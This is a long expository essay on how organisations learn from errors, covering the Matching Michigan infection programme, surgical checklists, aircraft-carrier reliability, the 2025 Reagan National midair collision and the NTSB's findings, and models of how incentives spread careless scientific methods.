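Between 2009 and 2011, a government agency ran a similar programme, *Matching Michigan*, in more than 200 English intensive-care units, which joined in four groups at different times. The adult units in the first group began with an average of 3.7 infections per 1,000 catheter days. By the end, the average across all adult units was 1.48, almost the same as in Michigan.

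But units that were still waiting to join improved as fast as those already in the programme. Each new group started with about the same infection rate that the previous group had reached. Infections that patients caught outside intensive care, which the programme did not target, fell just as quickly.

A trend like this can make almost any programme look successful. Suppose infections fall steadily everywhere from 3.7 to 1.48, and a unit joins an ineffective programme halfway through. Its rate starts at about 2.3 and ends at 1.48, an apparent improvement of more than a third. The English researchers could detect the trend because they had waiting groups for comparison, which the original Michigan study lacked.

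A falling trend probably doesn't explain all of Michigan's result. England's rate fell by roughly 5% a month, which would have removed about a seventh of Michigan's infections in the first three months, but Michigan reported a fall of 70%. Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues (2013), in *Explaining Matching Michigan*, also cite a later trial that randomly assigned hospitals elsewhere to the programme, which reduced infections by more than the background trend. In another study, deaths in hospital fell more in 95 Michigan hospitals than in 364 hospitals in the surrounding region, but deaths within 30 days did not. This is fairly good evidence for the whole package, though none of it tests the checklist alone.

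Dixon-Woods and colleagues spent about 910 hours observing 19 units to find out what had happened in England. Seventeen of the units took part in the programme. In one of these, staff said that it had transformed their work. It had strengthened existing efforts in five and changed little in the other eleven.

The eleven units were not necessarily careless. The recommended steps had been national policy since 2007, and hygiene was mostly very good in all 19 units. One consultant said the only new thing was wearing a hat. In another unit, somebody crossed out "Matching Michigan" on a file and wrote "Exceeding Michigan". The programme may have added little in England because many hospitals had already learned the lesson. The units waiting to join had also heard about the programme and may have started early, so it may have caused some of the background trend.

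However, staff often treated the checklist as paperwork. Staff in only eight of the 17 units understood that they should use it during line insertion, and only two units always did so. Others used it afterwards to audit what had happened. Only three units displayed their infection rates for staff to see. A senior nurse said that after managers sent emails demanding missing data, people went back to ticking boxes and lost interest in how doctors inserted the lines.

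Many English staff saw the programme as one more government order, and some suspected that officials would use the data to punish them. But some local leaders used its official status to obtain resources and to tell reluctant colleagues that good practice was now compulsory.

In the transformed unit, staff thought they had no serious problem until they saw their infection rate. A young consultant then asked senior nurses to watch central line insertions and interrupt any mistake, and he and the other consultants let the nurses watch them too. Infections fell to zero. A junior doctor elsewhere knew without a checklist that it was wrong to put in central lines wearing just a pair of gloves, but he said he had done so because his consultant did it that way and would not allow anything else.

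Organisations don't always correct themselves when they see their infection figures. Some units with high rates decided the data must be poor, and some with low rates saw no need to change, although they had not counted carefully. *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England* reports that units varied substantially in how they detected, diagnosed and reported infections. In response, a new programme set out in 2011 to build a standard national system for counting infections.

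### Which errors a list can catch

Reviews and audits published since 2025 have not settled the disagreement about surgery. *Modifiable Perioperative Practices for the Prevention of Postoperative Complications After Cardiac Surgery*, a narrative review, still associates checklists with fewer complications and deaths across many kinds of surgery. But an association can arise from a background trend or from differences between patients, as the Dutch and English cases show. In 2014, Urbach and colleagues wrote that no randomised trial had shown a surgical checklist to be effective. A narrative review can't make up for that, because it summarises existing studies without correcting for flaws in their designs.

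Audits show that many teams still skip the checks. *Compliance and completeness of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist*, an audit of a neurosurgical centre in Nepal, found that staff had not filled in the form for 38% of emergency operations. They had paused before the first cut in only 67% of emergencies and marked the surgical site in 20%. A hurried team is probably more likely to forget something, so the checklist goes unused in some of the cases where it could help most.

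*Prevalence of adverse events in hip and knee arthroplasties* defines an error as failing to carry out a planned action as intended, or carrying out a plan incorrectly. Checklists suit many errors of this kind, especially when the step is known in advance, easy to verify and still possible to correct. A missing antibiotic and a swab not yet counted meet all these conditions. A clumsy stitch does not, because a surgeon can complete every step on the list and still do one badly.

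Even an error that seems easy to catch with a checklist can get past one. *Safer and faster* cites an analysis which found that a checklist could have prevented only 21.1% of operations on the wrong side of the body. For example, a clinic may write "left" instead of "right" on the documents several days before the operation. Two people in the operating theatre then compare the patient's consent form with the schedule and agree on the wrong knee. They have checked separately, but their errors are correlated because both documents contain the same mistake.

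A checklist also can't reveal that the plan is wrong. A team can complete all 19 items for a patient who was misdiagnosed or who would have recovered without surgery. Somebody has to recognise that the operation is a mistake, and the checklist can at most give them a moment to say so.

Finally, the list may be out of date or wrong. *Checklists* (2009), a review of their use in medicine, argues that they democratise knowledge, so every patient can benefit from the best evidence whoever is on duty, but a mistaken item spreads just as widely. Some English consultants refused to wear hats and masks because they thought the evidence was weak. A nurse with authority to stop an insertion can enforce that item without knowing whether the consultants are right, so the hospital also needs someone who can review the evidence and change the list.

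## Aviation, from carrier flight decks to the 2025 Washington collision

Investigators routinely study serious aviation accidents, and airlines and regulators then change rules and equipment so that crews can avoid repeating accidents they have never heard of. Flying has become very safe, but in January 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. Air traffic controllers had first proposed moving the area's helicopter route after a near miss in 2013.

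### Young crews on a crowded deck

Some of the most hopeful evidence about dangerous work comes from aircraft carriers. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) describe what they saw aboard US Navy carriers at sea. Jets took off and landed on a short, moving runway while crews fuelled other jets with their engines running. Many of the sailors were about 20 years old. Almost the whole crew changed every forty months or so, and half of the officers left each year. Yet serious accidents were rare, and the researchers called bodies with this kind of record high-reliability organisations.

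No member of the crew understands the whole operation. Rochlin and colleagues doubt that anyone in the Navy knows every task needed to fly the aircraft safely and on time. An attempt to set up a computer system on the carrier *Carl Vinson* required somebody to enter almost everything there was to know about running the ship, which proved nearly impossible.

Overlapping checks make up for some of this ignorance. A landing jet hooks a cable stretched across the deck, and engines below brake the cable. The crew must set the engines for the aircraft's weight, because too heavy a setting can tear the hook off and too light a setting can let the aircraft roll off the end of the deck into the sea. Separate teams in different compartments set the four engines by hand, two other stations repeat the settings aloud, and as many as a dozen people may be listening. Experienced listeners let the routine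 chatter pass and react at once to anything that doesn't fit.

Keeping the teams apart makes their errors less correlated. If three listeners each independently missed one wrong setting in ten, all three would miss only one in a thousand. But all four teams take their instructions from the tower, where a mistake could mislead them all, so the tower has further checks of its own.

By April 1987, aircraft had landed on the carrier *Enterprise* 250,000 times. These landings took about a million settings, and there was no record of a wrong setting causing the loss of an aircraft. Rochlin and colleagues estimate that across the fleet about one setting in a million is wrong and has serious consequences. At that rate, a ship would have a 37% chance of getting through a million settings without such an error. *Enterprise*'s record is impressive, but it is no better than we should expect of an ordinary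 carrier.

The crew also train constantly. A typical middle-ranking officer is learning his present job, teaching his juniors and preparing for his next post at once. Long-serving petty officers move between ships and take their knowledge with them. Rochlin and colleagues think high turnover helps, because newcomers keep questioning how things are done and nobody has time to become complacent. But this depends on enough time at sea. When the Navy cut one carrier's preparation by two weeks to save money, the crew had to finish training during a difficult exercise, and the risks visibly rose.

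A carrier has a steep military hierarchy on paper, but when aircraft are flying, authority shifts to whoever sees the danger. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck has a duty to halt flight operations without asking a superior if he sees something badly wrong. Officers may criticise his judgement afterwards, but they don't punish him for a false alarm.

The written rules come largely from past mistakes. Rochlin and colleagues call the manuals a "book of historical errors", which tells sailors what not to do but not how to do the job well. Like other institutional memory, such rules can outlive their purpose. *Organizing for Reliability* retells a story about a gun drill in which nobody could explain what one soldier was doing, until a First World War veteran recognised that the soldier was holding the horses.

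In *Collective Mind in Organizations* (1993), Karl Weick and Karlene Roberts tried to explain how people with such partial knowledge fit their work together. In their account, each person keeps the joint task in mind and adjusts his part to it, which they call heedful interrelating. Suppose a sailor has finished fuelling a jet but waits to drag the hose across the deck because he has noticed that another jet is about to taxi past. To do this, he needs to understand more than his own instructions, but not the whole ship. If people stop paying this kind of attention, the joint work can go wrong even when everyone carries out his own task correctly.

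### Accidents that good practice cannot prevent

The sociologist Charles Perrow was much less hopeful. In *Normal Accidents* (1984) he argued that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. The parts of these systems affect each other in ways nobody foresaw, and are so tightly linked that a fault spreads before anyone understands it. Perrow called such accidents normal because the potential for them is built into the system's design. Adding a safety device doesn't always help, since it is one more part that can interact with the others.

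The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two views in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of near-accidents with American nuclear weapons, and his conclusions were closer to Perrow's. One of his cases is a bomber that crashed in 1968 near a radar station in Greenland while carrying nuclear bombs. Its crew was there to tell commanders whether the station still existed if the station's signals stopped. If one of the bombs had gone off, commanders would have lost contact with both the station and the bomber at once, which could have looked like a Soviet attack. Sagan also argued that organisations learn poorly from near misses because the people who know about them often have reasons to hide them or play them down.

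The Navy did not document wrong settings that somebody corrected in time, and the carrier study's estimate of one serious error in a million rests on what experienced crew members remembered. Reliability on the flight deck also does not guarantee reliability elsewhere on the ship. *Enterprise* had recently run aground on a rock off San Diego, possibly partly because the crew were engaged in an unusually demanding exercise.

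A crew can lose good habits quickly, too. APSF (2003), a newsletter on patient safety in anaesthesia, describes how crew members on the submarine *Greeneville* failed to question their commanding officer, although their jobs required it. In 2001 the submarine surfaced beneath a Japanese fishing training ship and sank it, killing nine people.

La Porte and Rochlin replied to Perrow and Sagan in 1994 that they had never claimed any organisation could avoid accidents for ever. They had wanted to know how some have so few. The reply is fair, and the disagreement is smaller than it first looks, because a system can be bound to fail eventually and still fail far less often than before. According to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*, the US Navy counted 776 aircraft destroyed in 1954 and seven in 2015. A smaller fleet, better jets and redesigned decks must explain a good part of that fall,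 so we can't tell from these figures how much the crews' practices contributed.

### How civil aviation stores lessons

Airlines have also become much safer. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, reported in 2018 that deaths per 100 million passengers on US commercial flights had fallen by 95% in twenty years. Better engines and instruments helped, and so did a system for learning from accidents through independent investigation, confidential reporting and binding changes.

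The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) independently investigates accidents to find their causes and recommend changes. It has less reason than the FAA or the airlines to protect past decisions, because it neither writes the rules nor runs the flights.

Accidents are rare, so investigators also want to hear about mistakes that did no harm. Pilots and controllers can report these to a system run by NASA, which removes names before sharing the reports. If a pilot breaks a rule by accident and reports it within ten days, the FAA will usually not fine her or suspend her licence. This immunity has exceptions, such as crimes, but it partly answers Sagan by giving people a reason to report mistakes they would otherwise hide.

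A lesson from an accident protects everyone only once it is binding. After an airliner and a small private plane collided in 1986 over Cerritos, a suburb of Los Angeles, Congress ordered airlines to install a collision-warning system that detects nearby aircraft. If one gets too close, the system tells the pilots to climb or descend, and they can follow that instruction without having heard of the Cerritos collision.

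The NTSB can recommend changes but cannot require them. Federal law requires the Department of Transportation to respond to the recommendations within 90 days, but the department can refuse them if it gives reasons. The FAA runs the country's air traffic control, so when a recommendation concerns a control tower, the FAA has to decide whether to change its own operations.

### The night of 29 January 2025

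Reagan National Airport lies beside the Potomac River, across from Washington. A helicopter route, Route 4, followed the river's east bank and passed under the path of aircraft landing on runway 33. Helicopters were supposed to stay below 200 feet. NTSB (2025) calculated that a helicopter at that height could pass only about 75 feet below a landing airliner, and closer if it strayed from the bank or the airliner came in low.

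The Board's chairwoman, Homendy (2026), told Congress how the collision happened in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*. An Army Black Hawk was flying south along the river for a pilot's annual evaluation, and its crew were using night vision goggles. An American Airlines jet was arriving from Wichita, and the controller had asked its crew to switch to runway 33.

| Time before the collision | What happened | What went wrong |
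|---|---|---|
| About 2 minutes | The controller told the helicopter crew about a jet "circling" to runway 33. | Radio interference removed the word "circling". |
| Moments later | The helicopter's instructor said he could see the jet and would keep clear of it. The controller agreed. | It was dark, and five airliners were approaching from the south. |
| About 20 seconds | Alarms went off in the tower and in the jet. | The jet's system gave no order to climb, because its designers had disabled such orders for aircraft descending below 900 feet. |
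| About 17 seconds | The controller told the helicopter to pass behind the jet. | Somebody in the helicopter pressed a microphone button, which blocked the words "pass behind that". |

The aircraft collided at about 278 feet, killing everyone on board both. According to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), it was the deadliest US aviation accident since November 2001.

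On paper the tower had overlapping checks, as a carrier does. An assistant was supposed to watch for conflicts, but she was writing down what the helicopters were doing. A supervisor was supposed to notice when the controller had too much work. He had been supervising for over two hours without the breaks that controllers get. He later said there had been only one helicopter at a time, but the controller was handling five helicopters and seven airliners about 90 seconds before the collision. The helicopter and the jet used different radio frequencies, so their crews had less chance to notice each other's mistakes than people listening on a carrier do.

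Everyone in the tower was relying on the helicopter crew to have seen the right jet. Controllers call this visual separation, and at Reagan National they used it constantly to keep traffic moving. In 1987, Rochlin and colleagues contrasted aircraft carriers with civil air traffic control, where fixed rules, such as keeping aircraft five miles apart, left a generous margin. Controllers at Reagan National had given up much of that margin by relying on pilots' eyesight.

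### Fifteen thousand close encounters

The FAA already had records of the danger. Between October 2021 and December 2024, there were 944,179 commercial flights to or from the airport and 15,214 "close-proximity events" between airliners and helicopters, about 13 a day (Michigan Public, 2025). In 85 of these events, the aircraft were within 1,500 feet of each other horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

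Most of these events were probably not near-collisions. The total matches the monthly average that Homendy gives only if it includes every case in which the two aircraft came within one nautical mile and 400 feet of altitude, which can be safe if the pilots see each other. The FAA also had no standard measure for comparing Reagan National with other airports, so nobody could easily tell whether 13 a day was unusual. But other records also suggested a risk of collision. Radar data contained 348 cases since 2018 in which an airliner and a helicopter on one of two routes near the airport came within 500 feet of each other. Pilots filed about 18 reports of close calls a year, and airliners' warning systems issued instructions to climb or descend about 15 times a month within ten miles of the airport.

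Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said "the data was there" but nobody had analysed it effectively, according to WTOP's *NTSB makes urgent recommendation to partially shut down helicopter route* (2025). This is true of the radar data, but it leaves out that controllers had recognised the danger without any such analysis. After an airliner and a military helicopter nearly collided in the same area in 2013, a group of controllers at the tower proposed moving or closing that part of Route 4. They repeated the proposal in later years.

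### Why nobody moved the route

The controllers' group was informal and had no power to change a route. Members recalled that senior managers never explained why they had turned the proposals down. The group then asked the FAA to mark the dangerous places on the helicopter chart as "hotspots". The FAA refused because hotspots were for aircraft moving on the ground and did not fit the specification for this kind of chart. Whoever gave that answer followed the procedure correctly but missed the controllers' warning.

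FAA rules also required a yearly review of helicopter route charts. Those reviews could have helped, but the agency could not produce a record of any for the Washington chart.

FAA staff did review individual events, but they mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule. An automatic system flagged 874 potentially risky events around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. Reviewers classified none of them as near midair collisions, although pilots and controllers reported close calls over the same period. If a helicopter at 200 feet passes 75 feet beneath an airliner and both crews have followed the rules, a reviewer looking for violations will find nothing wrong.

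The Army knew even less. It had no programme for analysing its helicopters' flight data, so its safety staff did not know that crews often flew above the altitude limit on the route. The brigade's pilots filed no hazard reports in the year before the collision. Fear doesn't seem to have been the reason, because they told investigators they felt free to raise concerns. A reporting system needs people who expect their reports to lead to something, and staff with time to read them. Until shortly before the collision, the brigade had one full-time safety manager for five battalions, and he could spend only half his time on flight safety.

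Nobody routinely told helicopter operators when one of their aircraft had set off an airliner's warning system. One operator changed its procedures as soon as it found out, so some of the others might well have done the same if they had been told.

Earlier safety measures had also lapsed. After two midair collisions in 2015, the NTSB asked the FAA to train controllers using those accidents as examples. The FAA ran a more general workshop in 2017, and investigators found no sign that it had repeated the workshop since. None of the controllers involved in the 2025 collision recognised the name of the method taught in the workshop. The tower had dropped a rule requiring supervisors to record when and why they put one controller in charge of both airliners and helicopters. The NTSB concluded that without the rule, supervisors were less likely to think about the risk.

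Finally, there was pressure to keep traffic moving. When controllers asked for fewer arrivals, managers often resisted, so controllers adopted what they called a "make it work" attitude. Rochlin and colleagues had seen something similar in the Navy, which they called a "can-do" organisation that is reluctant to admit it isn't ready. Skilled people can hide a bad design for years by coping with it, and the fewer accidents they have, the harder it becomes to argue for change.

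### Was this normalisation of deviance?

The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term normalisation of deviance in her study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart after launch in 1986. It means people come to regard a breach of their own standards as safe because they have repeatedly survived it. On earlier flights, engineers had found that hot gas was damaging rubber seals in the shuttles' boosters. The design was not supposed to allow this, but each safe return made some damage seem acceptable.

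A record without collisions is weak evidence of safety when accidents are rare. Suppose every pass within 500 feet has a one in 1,000 chance of ending in a collision. After 350 passes, there is still a 70% chance that there has been no collision, and people may feel reassured. Near Reagan National, which averaged 5.6 such passes a month, there would be a collision about once every 15 years at that level of risk.

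Vaughan's idea fits some of what happened in the tower. Pilots had so often promised to keep clear of each other, and done so, that the controller expected it to work again. Giving one person both jobs had also become routine, although the tower's procedures normally called for a separate helicopter controller at certain hours.

But it doesn't fit the main cause very well. The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* begins its statement of probable cause with the FAA's placement of a helicopter route close to a runway's approach path. That breached no standard, because the FAA had published the route itself and visual separation was legal. Three Army pilots told investigators they had assumed that staying below the published height would keep them clear of airliners. Army crews did breach the height limit, but the safety staff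 who should have objected didn't know, so they can't have grown used to it.

The controllers who knew the airspace best kept saying that it was dangerous, but those with the power to remove the danger did not act. This differs from normalisation of deviance, in which people stop noticing a danger.

### What has changed

The FAA restricted helicopters around the airport immediately after the collision. On 11 March 2025, the NTSB called the arrangement "an intolerable risk", and three days later the FAA removed the dangerous stretch of Route 4 from its charts. The Straits Times' *US Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate* reports that controllers at the airport may no longer rely solely on pilots to keep their aircraft apart by sight.

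In January 2026 the NTSB adopted 74 findings and 50 recommendations, 33 of them for the FAA and eight for the Army. Several recommendations concern near misses. The Board wants the FAA to define a close encounter objectively, publish a database of them, and tell everyone involved while the data is still available. It wants the Army to monitor its helicopters' flight data and find out why pilots don't file reports. It also asked for an independent review of the safety culture in the FAA's air traffic organisation. Some staff there had feared retaliation for raising problems, and one specialist would not speak to investigators until she had retired.

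In its letter to the FAA with these recommendations, the NTSB (2026) wrote that it "would appreciate" a response within 90 days. The history of a technology called ADS-B shows how little such requests can achieve. Aircraft in busy airspace already have to broadcast their position (ADS-B Out), but they don't have to carry equipment that shows pilots the positions of others (ADS-B In). The NTSB has recommended ADS-B In since 2008, according to CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz* (2026). In November 2024, two months before the collision, the FAA wrote that existing requirements were adequate. The Board's simulation suggests that ADS-B In could have warned the airliner's crew 59 seconds before the collision, about 40 seconds earlier than the system they had.

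Congress can make the change binding, but it has been slow too. A bill to do so failed in the House by one vote. In July the Board was still urging lawmakers to reconcile rival House and Senate versions (Ryan, 2026, *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill*). Lawmakers announced a deal on 17 November 2026, almost 22 months after the collision. It covers civilian aircraft, but the rules for military aircraft, such as the helicopter in the collision, were still under negotiation (Walsh, 2026, *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*).

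### Having to act on a near miss

On a carrier, a sailor who signals danger stops the flying, and the officers discuss afterwards whether he was right. At Reagan National, flights continued after each report, and controllers had to persuade someone more senior to change them. If nobody answered, the route stayed open. Both organisations collected warnings from people with a limited view of the operation, but only the Navy had a rule that made a warning take effect before anyone senior agreed with it.

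A regulator could write a similar rule for near misses. For example, a helicopter route could close automatically after three passes within 500 feet in one month, and stay closed until a named official gave written reasons for reopening it. There were an average of 5.6 such passes a month on the two routes near Reagan National, so the rule would very probably have forced a decision years before the collision. It should use radar data rather than voluntary reports, because pilots who need the route might stop reporting near misses if their reports could close it.

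Such a rule would have drawbacks. Police and medical helicopters use these routes, so when the NTSB asked the FAA to close Route 4, it also asked for an alternative. Somebody also has to choose the limit, and a bad choice could defeat the rule's purpose. If the limit is so low that the route closes every month, the official may soon sign the reopening form as automatically as some hospital staff tick boxes on a checklist.

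## Science, where selection can reward bad methods

Science has no official who can suspend a theory after three failed tests, as a regulator could close a helicopter route after three near misses. Scientists mostly choose their own problems and methods, and some care more about fame than truth. Several philosophers have argued that this helps science, because competition for credit spreads researchers over many approaches and gives them reasons to check each other's work. But the same competition can also spread methods that produce false findings, even if nobody cheats.

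### Chemists who want a prize

The philosopher David Hull gave a general account of this kind in his book *Science as a Process*. *Are Scientists Agents in Scientific Change?* (1988) reduces his mechanism to credit and checking. Scientists want credit, so they race to publish first. To move fast, they have to build on their rivals' results. A chemist who builds on a wrong measurement can lose a year, so she has a selfish reason to check the measurements she uses.

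Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, worked out how scientists' desire for credit could lead them to divide work sensibly. He imagined chemists looking for the structure of a very important molecule. They can take X-ray photographs or build models by guesswork, and everyone agrees that X-rays are more promising. If every chemist picks the more promising method, they all use X-rays, and if X-rays can't reveal this molecule's structure, they never find it.

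Suppose 30 chemists are trying to find a structure using either X-rays or models. X-rays have at most a 60% chance of success and models at most 30%, however many chemists use them. Each chemist who joins a method closes about 18% of the gap between its current chance and that maximum. If all 30 use X-rays, the community has a 60% chance of finding the structure. If 17 use X-rays and 13 use models, the chance rises to 86%, assuming, as Kitcher does, that the two methods can't both succeed.

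Now suppose the chemists care only about winning a prize, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win it. While all 30 use X-rays, each has a 2% chance of winning. The first to switch to models has a 5.4% chance, so she improves her odds by using the method she thinks is worse. Others follow until 21 are using X-rays and 9 are building models, at which point nobody gains by switching. The community's chance of success is then 84%, almost as high as it could be.

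This doesn't always work. If a method produces nothing until five people work on it, nobody wants to be the first to switch, and all the chemists stay with X-rays. Kitcher suggests that powerful laboratory directors could help, because when a director switches methods, her students switch too.

Stubbornness can also keep an idea alive. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists had apparently rigorous proofs that no force could move the continents. The geologist Alexander du Toit kept developing the theory of continental drift anyway, and geology benefited. He may have been unreasonable to do so on the evidence he had, which is the kind of case the independence thesis describes.

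Science gives nearly all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first, however close the others were. Michael Strevens, in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), explains this priority rule as a way of dividing effort among research programmes so that society benefits as much as possible. A second discovery of the same thing adds little, so it makes some sense to give it little credit.

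Hull described the benefits of competition as the work of an invisible hand, meaning that scientists bring them about without intending to. *Invisible hands and the success of science* (2000) objects that scientists designed many of their institutions to achieve the goals that Hull wanted to explain. If so, some of the wisdom belongs to the people who set up those institutions.

A more serious difficulty is that Kitcher's example depends on chemists being able to recognise a correct answer. A chemist who announces a wrong structure doesn't get the prize. In much of medicine and psychology, nobody can tell whether a published result is true without repeating the study. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) argues that the priority rule systematically discourages this, because a scientist who repeats someone else's work is not the first. Hull's credit and checking can therefore conflict.

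### Does it help to know less?

Poor communication can also keep a good idea alive. Zollman, in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, describes four medical researchers who don't know that a new treatment is better than the old one. They put the chance that it is better at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. Each works on the treatment she prefers, so only the last two test the new one. Each of their trials has a 40% chance of giving a misleading result. Suppose both do.

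If all four hear both results, even the most optimistic researcher's confidence falls to 46%. They all go back to the old treatment, which gives them no further evidence about the new one, so they never discover their mistake. If the optimist had known only her own result, she would still have been about 56% confident and would have run another trial.

Zollman then simulated small groups. In some, everyone saw everyone else's results. In others, the researchers formed a circle and each saw only her two neighbours' results. The circles settled on the better treatment more often, but they took much longer because evidence for the better treatment also spread slowly.

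*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated the simulations with a wider range of settings and found the benefit in only a small part of that range. Zollman had compared treatments that work 50% and 50.1% of the time. With ten researchers who each collect 1,000 observations per round, the circle's advantage falls below two percentage points if the better treatment works 51% of the time, and it vanishes at 52.5%. Larger groups also benefit less. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original treatments, fully connected groups chose correctly 99.1% of the time and needed 20 rounds on average, while circles always chose correctly but needed 1,977 rounds.

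So less communication helps only when evidence is scarce, because the group is small, the samples are small or the theories are hard to tell apart. Rosenstock and colleagues point out that these are odd circumstances in which to keep evidence from people. They suggest that some researchers should keep testing the option that looks worse, or that a field should demand more data before it drops a theory. This seems better advice than limiting communication, since it protects the group from early bad luck without withholding any data.

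In all these models, the researchers report every result and never change their methods. Real journals prefer results that support the hypothesis. According to *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research*, 98% of antidepressant trials with positive results are published, compared with 48% of those with negative results.

### How careless methods spread

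A laboratory's power and false-positive rate largely describe how well it tests hypotheses. Power is the chance of a positive result when the hypothesis is true, and the false-positive rate is the chance of one when the hypothesis is false. Suppose one hypothesis in ten is true, journals publish only positive results, and two labs each test 1,000 hypotheses.

| | Careful lab | Careless lab |
|---|---|---|
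| Power | 80% | 30% |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 15% |
| Positive results from the 100 true hypotheses | 80 | 30 |
| Positive results from the 900 false hypotheses | 45 | 135 |
| Published findings | 125 | 165 |
| Share of published findings that are true | 64% | 18% |

The careless lab publishes 32% more papers. Its head may be honest. She uses small samples, tries several analyses and reports the one that gives the clearest result, because her own supervisor taught her to do research that way.

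Suppose universities hire by counting papers, so a lab that publishes twice as much has twice as many students who go on to start their own labs. Those students keep using the methods they learned. At the start, one lab in a hundred is careless.

| Generation | Careless labs | Published findings that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 63% |
| 10 | 14% | 56% |
| 20 | 72% | 29% |
| 30 | 98% | 19% |

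After 30 generations, the field publishes 31% more findings than at the start, but 61% fewer true ones. A dean who counted papers would see steady progress. Selection improves whatever determines who survives and gets copied, which here is the number of papers. Discovery therefore improves only as long as publishing more papers goes along with discovering more.

Students spend years inside a lab learning how it works, whereas the rivals of a well-run Indian mill couldn't see its routines. Students therefore copy a lab's methods, including the bad ones, much more faithfully than rivals could copy the mill's.

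Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, simulated this process in more detail. Their model has 100 labs. Each has a level of power, a level of effort put into rigour (from 1 to 100), and a rate at which it repeats published studies instead of testing new ideas. More effort means fewer false positives but slower research. As in the example above, one new hypothesis in ten is true, and journals publish new findings only if they are positive.

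Labs earn credit for what they publish. At each step, the program closes one of the older labs, then picks ten labs at random. The one with the most credit founds a new lab, which inherits its methods with occasional small changes. No lab cheats or changes its methods to get ahead.

The labs start with an effort of 75, a power of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%. When power is fixed and effort can change, effort falls towards the minimum. By the model's formulas, a lab at minimum effort has a false-positive rate of 67% and gets positive results from 68% of its new hypotheses, and about 88% of those positive results are false. When effort is fixed and power can change, the labs end up confirming every hypothesis they test, which Smaldino and McElreath admit no real lab could get away with.

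The assumption that journals never publish negative results matters a great deal. If journals published at the rates reported for antidepressant trials, the careless lab in the first table would have only about 4% more papers than the careful one. Careless labs would then need about 127 generations to grow from 1% to half of the field, compared with 17 if journals publish only positive results. But careless labs in the simulation also work faster, an advantage they would keep whatever journals published.

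### Why repeating studies does not stop it

Repeating studies can catch false findings, but in Smaldino and McElreath's model it only slowed the decline in labs' effort. Effort still fell to its minimum, even when half of all studies were replications. Smaldino and McElreath had made replication as attractive as they could. Journals published every replication, and each earned half as much credit as a new finding. A lab whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times what it had gained by publishing it.

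The reason is that the top labs do most of the training. Suppose that over its lifetime a careful lab publishes 8 findings, 3 of them false, and a careless one publishes 20, 14 of them false. These figures are close to what the model implies for labs with efforts of 75 and 15 over 100 steps. Each finding earns one point. There is a 5% chance that another lab exposes any given false finding, in which case the lab that published it loses 100 points.

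Careful labs finish with −7 points on average and careless ones with −50. But 49% of the careless labs are never caught, and they finish with 20 points, more than any careful lab can get. If five labs of each kind compete and the one with the most points trains the next generation, a careless lab wins 96% of the time. A harsher penalty wouldn't change this, because the winners are labs that are never caught. More replications would help, but Smaldino and McElreath cite an estimate that researchers have replicated less than 1% of psychological studies.

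Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023) later checked the model in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*. They rebuilt it from the published description, and the programmer looked at the original code only afterwards. The main result held, but they found a coding error. In the runs where new labs could inherit their founder's tendency to replicate, the original program had ignored the inherited rate.

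With the error corrected, replications rise to nearly 100% of all studies after about 730,000 steps, because a lab can always publish them. But the labs that replicate carelessly do best, so effort keeps falling. Eventually new hypotheses yield positive results so easily that labs go back to testing them. The error had gone unnoticed for more than six years in a paper that many others relied on, and Kohrt and colleagues doubt that an ordinary review of the code would have caught it.

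### Sixty years of small samples

A simulation can show only that honest scientists could drift into bad methods, so Smaldino and McElreath also looked at the statistical power of real studies. The psychologist Jacob Cohen had warned in 1962 that most psychology studies were too small to detect the effects they were meant to find. Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of studies published between 1960 and 2011, mostly in the social and behavioural sciences. On average, the studies had a 24% chance of detecting a small effect, and this figure showed no sign of rising over the period.

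Half a century of advice should have made some difference if ignorance were the whole problem. But statistical power would also be low if researchers couldn't afford larger samples, and some of them may understand their incentives perfectly well. *Reproducibility of science* quotes a different model, in which researchers who want the best career should run small studies with 10% to 40% power, and half of their published findings are wrong as a result. Scientists who planned their careers this way would leave much the same record as honest ones favoured by selection. Smaldino and McElreath think that reality is probably a mixture of the two.

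The pressure to publish seems to have grown. Evolutionary biologists whom the French research agency CNRS hired as junior researchers in 2005 had published 12.5 papers on average, and those hired in 2013 had published 22. The increase could partly reflect larger teams sharing authorship. Anything that makes papers easier to produce, without making their findings easier to check, should add to the pressure.

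Smaldino and McElreath don't claim that real science is as bad as the science in their model. Many hiring committees read candidates' work, and researchers also gain from the respect of colleagues who know which labs are careful. How far a field's methods decline probably depends on how much weight its committees give to such judgements relative to the number of publications.

### Accepting a paper before its results exist

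One remedy is the registered report, for which a researcher sends the journal her hypothesis and methods before she collects any data. Reviewers can ask for a larger sample or a better test. If they approve the plan, the journal agrees to publish the paper whatever the result, provided she follows the plan. Neither she nor the editor has to be indifferent to the result, because the decision to publish comes before it.

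*Preregistration in practice* reports that Scheel and colleagues compared registered reports in psychology with ordinary papers. The results supported the hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and in 96% of the ordinary papers.

One objection is that researchers may submit different hypotheses as registered reports than they test in ordinary papers. Someone with a risky idea may want a promise of publication before spending a year on it, and someone who doubts a famous result may choose this format to test it again. We would expect both to produce more negative results even if the format changed nobody's behaviour.

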